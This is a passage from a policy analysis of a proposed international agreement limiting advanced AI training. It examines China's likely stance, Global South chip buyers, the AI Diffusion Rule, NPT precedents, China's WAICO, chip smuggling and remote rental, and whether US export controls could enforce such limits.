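Judging by its record, China does not object to coercion in general. It voted for the sanctions on North Korea, belongs to a treaty that bars trade with non-members, and has written extraterritorial export controls of its own. Its officials usually object specifically to unilateral sanctions that lack the UN's authority. That position is convenient for China, which has a veto at the UN, but it is compatible with enforcement that China helps to control.

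An objection to being the target of US controls fits China's behavior much better. It explains why Chinese officials attack controls on Malaysia's chip purchases as an attempt to suppress Chinese companies. It is also consistent with China joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made it one of the privileged nuclear-weapon states, although China had stayed out for more than two decades on the same terms. If this is China's objection, China and the US could lead an agreement jointly. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give China a veto and hold American developers to the same limits as Chinese ones.

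Nobody can yet rule out that China would object even to equal limits on AI, because no government has seriously offered it any. The test ban and the chemical weapons treaty show that China can accept restraint and inspectors, but it never expected chemical weapons to drive its economy. A single refusal would prove little, because a government may refuse a good offer to get a better one.

Before anyone drafts a treaty, smaller steps would give some evidence of whether China takes shared limits seriously. China could use the new channel to report an embarrassing failure in one of its own models, or let American experts repeat a Chinese company's safety tests before a release. Either step would be good evidence that it does, because China would give up some secrecy and get no chips in return. If China refused even after Washington offered to do the same, that would be evidence that it doesn't.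 If Beijing used its April regulations against the November chip rule, that would confirm that China objects to being the target, which is already fairly clear.

The United States could learn most about whether China would join by offering to lift some chip controls once inspectors confirmed that both countries were keeping to a shared limit. China should be interested in that offer if it objects only to being the target of the controls. If it refused and asked for the chips without the inspections, the case for a jointly led agreement would be much weaker. The offer would also test whether the United States would let inspectors into its own data centres and give up some of its leverage when they found that China had complied.

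Joint leadership would also require China to help enforce the agreement by stopping Huawei from supplying countries that TSMC had to refuse. The sanctions on North Korea suggest that China would vote for such a measure more readily than it would enforce it. An agreement could start with a case where Huawei would lose a real order, so that the other members could see whether the shipments stopped.

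## Whether the Global South would accept conditional access to chips

Indonesia, like other dependent buyers, objects to having no part in setting the conditions that American controls place on buying advanced processors. China objects to being the target of those controls, which Indonesia seldom is. American officials have not said that they want to hold back Indonesian industry, and Indonesian companies can buy the processors if they meet the conditions.

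That complaint should be easier to settle than China's, because negotiators could give Indonesia a say over the conditions without loosening the limits on AI. But they would need to know whether Indonesia cared most about having a say, getting more chips, or living under the same rules as everyone else, since governments in the Global South differ on this.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to rank all the world's chip buyers by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups.

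| Group | Who was in it | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The US and 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | No licence needed |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, the Gulf states and most of Africa | Licence-free up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year, with a national cap of about 50,000 for 2025 to 2027 |
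| Embargoed | 23 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Licences normally refused |

A government in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to match American security standards. Large cloud companies that BIS trusted could exceed the cap, but none could put more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

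The cap was generous for most of these countries. Cassava, an African technology company, planned in 2025 to install about 12,000 Nvidia processors across five countries over several years. But xAI, an American developer, had already put 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors in a single data centre in Memphis. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also predicted that India would reach its limit quickly.

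An agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to be stricter than the BIS cap. BIS wanted to keep the largest clusters in friendly countries, and a cap was enough for that. But at the rate Scher and colleagues use, 50,000 H100s would reach the training limit in their draft treaty in under six hours. A treaty that limited training would therefore require inspections of much smaller clusters, and buyers would face more intrusive conditions than those they complained about in 2025.

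India and Israel protested at being left out of the favoured group, and European Union officials objected on behalf of members such as Poland and Portugal. No country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East was in the favoured group, although the ranking did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones.

In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the Indian law student Shivam Kumar objects that chip-buying countries in the middle group had no international forum in which to contest their ranking, no right to an explanation and no appeal. BIS did invite comments, but Kumar argues that foreign governments could not use them to challenge the basis of the ranking. He concedes that fairer criteria would still sort countries into classes, and that technologically stronger states would still have more influence over the criteria. But he argues that the countries being sorted should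 help write the criteria and be able to ask for a review.

Carnegie also faults BIS for never mentioning in the rule that a country might move from the middle group to the favoured one, an omission that a paragraph could have fixed. Carnegie thought that stating this possibility openly would strengthen Washington's bargaining position and make the policy look less like a plan to exclude the Global South permanently.

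On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. American chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, so its withdrawal is only weak evidence that buyers' protests can change US policy.

Washington then bargained with buyers one at a time. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest processors to each of two companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to a headline carried by MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, it later relaxed its curbs on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran. That support was unrelated to how safely the chips would be used in Abu Dhabi.

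In March 2026, news reports described a draft Commerce Department rule that would have brought back licensing for almost the whole world. Small orders would have received a light review. For clusters of around 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government might have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI. The department withdrew the draft later that month. The November 2026 rule was narrower and targeted suspected smuggling routes.

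The narrower approach is unfair in its own way. Carnegie warned in 2025 that controls on South-East Asia would push smugglers elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and that BIS would then have to extend its controls to those places. Brazil is now on the list. So is Malaysia, although since July 2025 its government has required companies to give 30 days' notice before exporting or transhipping American AI chips. Malaysian officials may have enforced that requirement badly, but they could reasonably ask what would have kept their country off the list.

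### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Diffusion Rule lasted four months, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has divided countries into those allowed nuclear weapons and those not allowed them since 1970. About 191 states belong to the treaty, including nearly all of the Global South, which makes it the best evidence that countries will accept a permanently unequal agreement about a dangerous technology.

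The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. These five states accept inspections only by choice, at sites they select. All other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. No member can move from one class to the other, because the classes depend on whether a state had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

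The other members got three things in return. A state that gave up the bomb could expect its neighbours to give it up too. Article IV recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to help each other with it if they could. In Article VI, all members, including the five, promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The security part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain has held up best. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. But the treaty could not protect its members from the nuclear powers. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined in 1994 after Russia, the US and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

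The treaty's promise of technology brought real but uneven benefits. The IAEA helps developing countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding and reactor safety, but only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and exporters have tightened their rules several times since the treaty took effect. This is part of the grievance that Stauffacher warns could spread to AI.

The five have done least about disarmament. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and China is adding to its stockpile. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

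The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave the members without nuclear weapons their one strong chance to press the five nuclear powers. They agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for promises that included a treaty banning nuclear tests. The US and China never ratified the test ban, and the members without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. An AI agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would let chip buyers make that threat at each renewal, but it would also give impatient members regular opportunities to leave.

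The nuclear precedent may offer only weak support for chip denial. Well over 100 states had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1992, when the main nuclear exporters as a group began requiring customers to put all their nuclear activities under inspection. Some exporters, including the US, had required this earlier. Most of the states that joined had no realistic plan for a bomb and wanted their neighbours not to have one, so they gave up little and gained some security. Fear of losing supplies probably explains few of their decisions.

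### What India got by staying out

India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the negotiations in the 1960s, it argued that the nuclear powers should accept obligations matching those they asked of others. It has called the treaty discriminatory ever since, and its officials have compared the division between states allowed nuclear weapons and those that aren't to apartheid. India also had a more practical reason to refuse, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty let China keep its weapons without giving India a firm guarantee of protection.

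India refused to accept international limits on its nuclear program and lost much of its foreign help as a result. After it exploded a nuclear device in 1974, Canada and the US cut back their assistance, and exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Indian engineers struggled for decades to obtain uranium and reactor parts. India tested weapons again in 1998.

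The United States then reversed its policy, mainly because it wanted India as a partner against China. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors, kept them out of its military ones, and gained access to the world nuclear market without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan asked for the same exemption but did not get it.

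Suppliers withheld nuclear exports from India for over three decades, but India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the suppliers eventually granted it an exception. An Indian official might conclude that a country of India's size can refuse unequal terms in an AI agreement, wait, and negotiate an exception. Officials in Pakistan or Brazil might instead conclude that the rules are relaxed for countries Washington needs. Brazil, like India, called the treaty discriminatory for years, but it joined in 1998.

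An AI agreement modelled on this treaty might therefore attract most countries but not the few in the Global South that are best able to develop advanced AI themselves.

### An AI version

An AI agreement could similarly offer protection from dangerous systems that others might build, access to chips or AI services, and limits on the leading powers. It could improve greatly on the nuclear bargain by imposing those limits from the start. The draft by Scher and colleagues would immediately restrict American and Chinese developers, whereas Article VI only obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate. Diplomats from countries such as Brazil, who have long been told that disarmament is coming, would notice that difference.

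The security benefit of an AI agreement would be harder to argue for than that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When that treaty opened for signature in 1968, governments knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima, and a government could name the neighbour it worried about. The danger from advanced AI is disputed, and the systems that might cause it would probably come from American or Chinese laboratories. A Kenyan minister who doubts the danger would see the agreement as a solution to other countries' problems.

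Restrictions on chips would also reach much further than restrictions on nuclear power. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, but AI is spreading into medicine, farming and public administration. This makes access to chips more valuable as an inducement, but also makes buyers more suspicious of anyone who controls it. A country's main loss from accepting the conditions would depend on its ambitions. Lesotho would give up almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, while the UAE, which has spent heavily on its own models, would give up a national project.

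### What different buyers want

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, divide developing countries by what they can do with AI and what they want from its governance. They put most African Union members in a group that cares mainly about development, and South-East Asian states in one that tries to balance competing rules. India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia want to shape the rules and keep control of their own technology. Small island states mostly take their rules from international bodies. Cai and Guan expect these countries to cooperate on specific problems, such as the price of computing power, rather than form a bloc.

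At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI was also about ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. A year later India held its own summit, where 86 countries, including the UAE, backed a declaration on AI (The National, 2026). India also signed Pax Silica, the American supply-chain declaration, that month. So India will work with Washington when the terms are loose, but this is little evidence of whether it would give up the right to train its own frontier models.

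Brazil puts more weight on who decides. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the summit in India that control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few leads to domination rather than innovation. Philip Pettit would probably also call this domination. Lula wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance.

African governments ask mostly for money and infrastructure. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, they called for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa, less than 6 percent of the American total. A guaranteed right to buy 50,000 processors is worth little to a country that cannot pay for or power them. Cheap access to somebody else's data centre would help more, as would a fund like the one under the ozone treaty.

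The Gulf states want the chips and can afford them. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. According to Carnegie, months of negotiation over that deal and the American licences that followed frustrated both companies. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown that they will accept demanding conditions if the reward is large enough. But they have done so for their own benefit, and might be much less willing to accept a cap on how capable their models could become.

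All these governments can speak at the United Nations, but the talks there do not yet decide anything about chips. The General Assembly voted in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay against. At the dialogue in July, the US argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters. Neither country offered developing countries a vote on export licences.

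### China's rival offer

A week after that dialogue, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Xi Jinping called the organization an answer to the Global South, in a speech quoted by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

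SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the organisation's 37 members as of August. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, but not India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria or Egypt. About ten of the 37, including China, had been in the Diffusion Rule's embargoed group, and none had been in the favoured one. In November China became the first member to ratify the treaty, and its foreign ministry by then counted 38 founders, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

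A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. The organisation is to train officials and engineers, match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and support open-source software. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists harmonising technical standards among its functions. None of these tasks involves inspecting data centres, licensing chips or punishing anybody. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) says that members may continue to cooperate with third parties, and that joining will not place unnecessary limits on their development of AI.

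The long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that these governments have chosen China over the US, or that they would refuse an American offer. Joining required very little of them. It was also not a protest against the November licence rule, since Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had signed four months before BIS issued it. The list does show that many governments want an organisation that focuses mainly on development, and that a US-led agreement would have to compete with one that requires almost nothing of its members.

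China's offer is weaker on hardware. A ministry in Nairobi can download a Chinese open-source model without permission, but China makes too few advanced chips to replace American supply for all the countries on the list. SESEC also notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese standards. Relying on China could turn out to be much like relying on the United States.

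The organisation would also make it awkward for China to co-lead an AI agreement with the US. Beijing has promised the organisation's members no unnecessary constraints, but it would have to tell them that Huawei could not supply any country that rejected the agreement. It might also have to restrict the open-source models it has been giving away. Chinese diplomats could argue that limits on dangerous systems are necessary, but members who joined for free technology might feel that China had changed sides.

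### Access, voice or equal treatment

Cai and Guan argue that inclusive governance depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision", meaning that a country should be able to test models, build its own datasets and get computing power, rather than just sign an agreement. They work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and China presents itself as a provider of this kind of help, but the evidence from elsewhere mostly supports them. China and India joined the ozone treaty after its members agreed to help developing countries pay for compliance. The Gulf states accepted chips with strict conditions attached. Most governments adopted FATF's standards even though they had little say over them.

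Access to chips probably matters most to the largest number of countries, provided it comes in a form they can use. Equal treatment seems to matter more to India and perhaps to Brazil, whose decisions would carry extra weight because they are large enough to build serious AI programmes and smaller countries may follow them. There is less evidence that the lack of a vote keeps governments from joining. It may matter more after they join, when someone proposes a new condition and they cannot block it.

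None of this is firmly established, because governments have rarely had to choose. The Diffusion Rule would have shown which of them would adopt American security standards to double their chip caps, but Washington withdrew it too soon. Negotiators could test this better by offering comparable countries different packages. One would guarantee a supply of chips but give no vote on the rules, another would give a vote but no guaranteed supply, and a third would apply the same inspections to American and local data centres but promise nothing else. If most governments took the guaranteed supply and India held out for equal inspections, that would support the ranking suggested here. Diplomats could ask governments about these packages privately before any treaty existed, but a government's answer would be more believable once it had to list its own data centres for inspection.

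Responses to the November rule could offer evidence sooner. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil could track chips more closely so that BIS removes them from the list, which would suggest that access matters most to them. They could instead demand that a regional or UN body judge their record, or that American-owned data centres on their territory follow the same rules as local ones. If their companies switched to Huawei after BIS had refused them licences, that would show only that they needed chips, but a switch while American licences were still available on reasonable terms would be a sign that they minded depending on the United States.

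## Whether US leverage is dependable enough to enforce an agreement

A buyer that can switch to Huawei has less to fear from losing American licences. Chip denial deters cheating only if it hurts, evasion is hard, Washington carries out its threats, and the denial ends when the other state complies. In the compliance condition, Chinese substitutes and broken promises of relief lower *L*, while smuggling and American hesitation lower *p*.

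### What China can make for itself

Chinese chipmakers are still far from replacing Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls block its most important ways of expanding. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

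Black-market prices show that denying China Nvidia's best chips still hurts it. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips now costs $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Few buyers would pay that if a Huawei system did the job as well. Market shares are less informative. Analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, and ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) relays Huawei's claim that it already outsells Nvidia there. But Huawei's share would rise even if its output stood still, because Nvidia is not allowed to sell its best chips in China.

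Huawei's chips also depend on imported machines. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 910B with deep ultraviolet lithography machines, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025). SMIC gets fewer usable chips from its most advanced process than TSMC does. China still relies on outside suppliers, and spent $38 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in a single year. Huawei is trying to end that reliance at a research centre with 30,000 employees.

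As Chinese chips replace Nvidia's, US leverage will depend less on withholding chips and more on withholding chipmaking machines, spare parts and repairs. ASML and Tokyo Electron supply many of these, so Washington would need Dutch and Japanese cooperation more than it does now.

A country with even a weak chip industry could violate a strict agreement. If Huawei's chips are a third as fast as Nvidia's H100, then 8,000 of them, one percent of what Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025, would reach the training limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in under five days. Denying China access to the US-controlled supply chain might deter it from exceeding the limit by making that expensive, but could not prevent it.

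Better software also weakens US leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers now gain more from efficient methods and less from raw computing power, citing the cheap, capable models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. American developers can use the same methods on more chips, so export controls may still keep China behind them, but the controls are much less useful for keeping China below a fixed level of capability.

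### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics say the controls gave China its reason to build its own chips. Lind and Mastanduno argue that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to write more efficient code and combine different kinds of chips, and that American sanctions arguably left Huawei stronger. Before the controls, a Chinese cloud company would normally have bought Nvidia's chips, which were faster and ran familiar software. Afterwards, it had a reason to help Huawei fix its products.

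Defenders of the controls reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the US imposed them. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, called for much greater self-sufficiency. BIS first applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020. On this view, China would have built its own chips anyway, and the controls at least kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of its factories.

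The government's plans came first, but many of Huawei's customers came later. The disagreement is over whether those customers helped Huawei more than the missing machines hurt it. For now the lack of machines seems to matter more, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. That could change if Chinese toolmakers succeed, and steady orders from Chinese chip factories help fund their work.

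Lifting the controls might not bring back the old customers. According to Bessent, Chinese companies placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed its sale.

Foreign suppliers can also weaken US controls by designing American parts out of their products. Lind and Mastanduno report that this happened with satellites, where strict US controls helped cut American companies' share of the world market from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. ASML could not quickly replace Cymer's light sources, but makers of simpler equipment might find other suppliers.

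### Smuggled chips

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting them in, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had followed American export rules but could not control what happened to its chips further down the supply chain.

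Senators asked mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said that computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. It says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is still investigating.

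That investigation has lasted about two years, far longer than a thirty-day emergency suspension, which is a bad sign for an AI agreement. American officials, Singapore's police and the manufacturer have all examined the same buyer, but none has publicly established where its chips went.

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

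Part of their evidence is public trade data. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Such gaps arise because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a server that went from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears only in the Chinese figure. The servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues infer that many contained AI chips, and value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

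The method is reasonable but rough, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis also sells data of this kind. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight processors, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 processors. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years or from routes missing from these records. Even 220,000 processors would be a serious failure for an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would require members to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

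Location tracking might make smuggling harder. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that their AI chips remain in authorised places. Such tracking could have resolved the question about Megaspeed's boxes, but only once the chips were plugged in.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies had less need to smuggle chips if they could rent them. US export law restricted shipping chips, but a developer in Beijing could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Lind and Mastanduno quote an analyst who pointed out in 2023 that this was legal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies did it, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

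The November 2026 rule addresses this gap by making the licence for a chip depend on who will use the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit on rentals to Chinese companies, about 760 H100s, applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later rented them to Chinese ones could also need a licence. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

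Businesses reacted to the rule at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro held back servers that customers had already ordered, and that banks paused loans for related projects. These reactions support the case made by defenders of US leverage, because companies changed their plans before BIS had punished anyone under the rule.

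Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule still lets Chinese companies build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. They may also rent less than the limit elsewhere, and 760 H100s would take about fifteen days to reach the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The rule's stated purpose, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. An AI agreement would need a much lower limit that also applied to American customers.

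### Washington's changes of course

Washington has tightened and loosened its controls on China repeatedly since 2025.

| Date | US decision | Effect on controls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Restricts Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet earlier limits for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Tells suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China | Tighter |
| By August 2025 | Allows sales of the H20 and the software again | Looser |
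| September 2025 | Extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opens the way to licensed sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Chatham House calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and notes that the administration put a 25 percent tariff on the H200 while Congress was pushing to tighten controls. But Washington has never allowed China to buy Nvidia's best chips during this period, and the changes affected only chips a step or more below those. An AI agreement with a fixed training limit would need firmer controls, since older chips would be enough to exceed the limit.

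Officials have also disagreed about whether to enforce existing rules. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Even if Lutnick did not delay for that reason, other governments can infer from the remark that the president considers good relations with Beijing an understandable reason to hold back. The press release for the November rule says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS (2026), part of Lutnick's department, issued it.

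Enforcement can also conflict with American business interests. Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November, and Trump supported his return. The Korea Times reports that Trump has acknowledged being influenced by a falling stock market. A president worried about share prices might hesitate to cut off one of Nvidia's large customers, though probably not a small country that buys few chips.

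### Controls as bargaining chips

The US allowed sales of H20 chips and software to China again in 2025, reportedly because China had eased its limits on critical minerals. A state caught training a forbidden AI system could likewise trade minerals for renewed access to chips and keep the system, so it would have less reason to fear a cutoff.

A state that complies could still lose its chips in a tariff dispute unrelated to AI, which makes compliance worth less to it. In the earlier invented example, a one-in-five chance of each outcome would reduce the expected cost of cheating from $27 billion to about $17 billion, less than the $20 billion gain from cheating.

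Trading away controls helps defenders' case in one way, because it shows that Washington can lift them when it gets what it wants, and an AI agreement would itself trade chips for restraint. US leverage becomes less dependable when Washington trades the same controls for something else. So far, the US has lifted controls more readily for states with something to trade than for states that simply tried to meet its concerns. China got its software back, but Malaysia came under a new licence requirement even after it began requiring notice of chip exports.

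During the Cold War, American officials were also tempted to use export controls for other diplomatic goals. Presidents Carter and Reagan tightened them in response to the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland, while some State Department officials wanted to ease them in return for arms control. Lind and Mastanduno report that companies complained this "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts.

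A treaty could reduce the problem by reserving certain controls for breaches of the AI limits and specifying what a country must do to have them lifted. A president could still trade those controls away, but other governments could then point to the clause the US had broken.

### The Cold War embargo

From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: the controls kept expanding, restricted goods leaked, and allies quarreled over enforcement. They see all three problems again in the controls on China.

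CoCom's list of controlled goods grew partly because so much technology has both military and civilian uses, and partly because officials feared being blamed for leaving something out. In the 1980s the Pentagon wanted to control personal computers that people could buy almost anywhere. The list became harder to enforce as it grew.

The best-known leak came to light in 1987, when American analysts found unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had sold the Soviets the advanced milling machinery used to make them. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. Washington had also weakened the system by asking for exceptions for its own companies, including one that sold machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved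 Soviet missiles. Other members then asked for more exceptions of their own. Allies might react similarly today if Washington approves American chip sales to China while demanding that ASML stop servicing machines there.

Lind and Mastanduno expect export controls to work less well against China than they did against the Soviet Union. They say the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted but could not use it well, because managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands, three turns and the direction. Chinese companies, by contrast, face real competition and have already mastered solar panels, batteries and telecoms equipment.

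Their comparison is persuasive about the long run but less decisive for an AI agreement. The Soviet Union could use a smuggled milling machine for decades, whereas a leading AI company needs a constant, very large supply of new chips. An agreement could also offer a settled way to earn access, which CoCom did not offer Moscow.

Lind and Mastanduno accept that chokepoint controls work best early, before the target adapts. US leverage may therefore be better suited to enforcing a pause of a few years than a permanent limit.

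### Who would punish the United States

Suppose that an American company secretly trained a system above the agreed limit with the government's approval. BIS would hardly cut off its chips.

Supplier states could, in principle, enforce an agreement against the United States by restricting its chip supply. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its processors and largely on South Korean companies for their memory, and advanced chip factories in Arizona need ASML's machines. The Netherlands could refuse an export licence for a machine bound for Arizona under its own law. But American companies could keep training on the chips they already had, and Washington could retaliate by withholding Cymer's light sources from ASML. Taiwan could do the most damage but is among the least likely to try, because it depends on American support against China. A treaty that required all the supplier states to act together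 after a vote would make retaliation against any one of them less effective.

China could answer an American breach by restricting mineral exports again, but that would do little to slow an AI developer. Beijing would also be deciding for itself whether a rival had complied, which it objects to Washington doing.

Congress could write the agreement's limits into a statute that applies directly to the companies that train AI and carries criminal penalties. Legislation would probably be necessary, since the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaty obligations have no direct force in American courts until Congress passes a law implementing them. The statute would work best against a company that cheated without the government's approval, because the Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute a project the president had approved.

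Congress could also make it harder for a president to trade the controls away. In 2017 it gave itself at least thirty days to review certain decisions to relax sanctions on Russia. ABC News reports that a current bill would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. But a president can veto a resolution blocking such a decision, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop one. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

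Congressional oversight can at least expose weak enforcement. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee that questioned Huang has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. But Huang's hearing came about two years after the Megaspeed investigation began, whereas an illegal training run could finish in weeks.

If the US broke the agreement, the most direct penalty would be for China to stop keeping the limits too. Each side enforces the agreement this way in the tariff model that Downs and colleagues use. The penalty would deter the US only if American leaders valued Chinese restraint more than their own freedom to exceed the limits, and only if China could credibly catch up once it resumed development. The further US controls set China back, the weaker this penalty becomes. If unrestrained AI is as dangerous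 as Scher and colleagues believe, the penalty would also endanger every other country, including those that had kept the rules.
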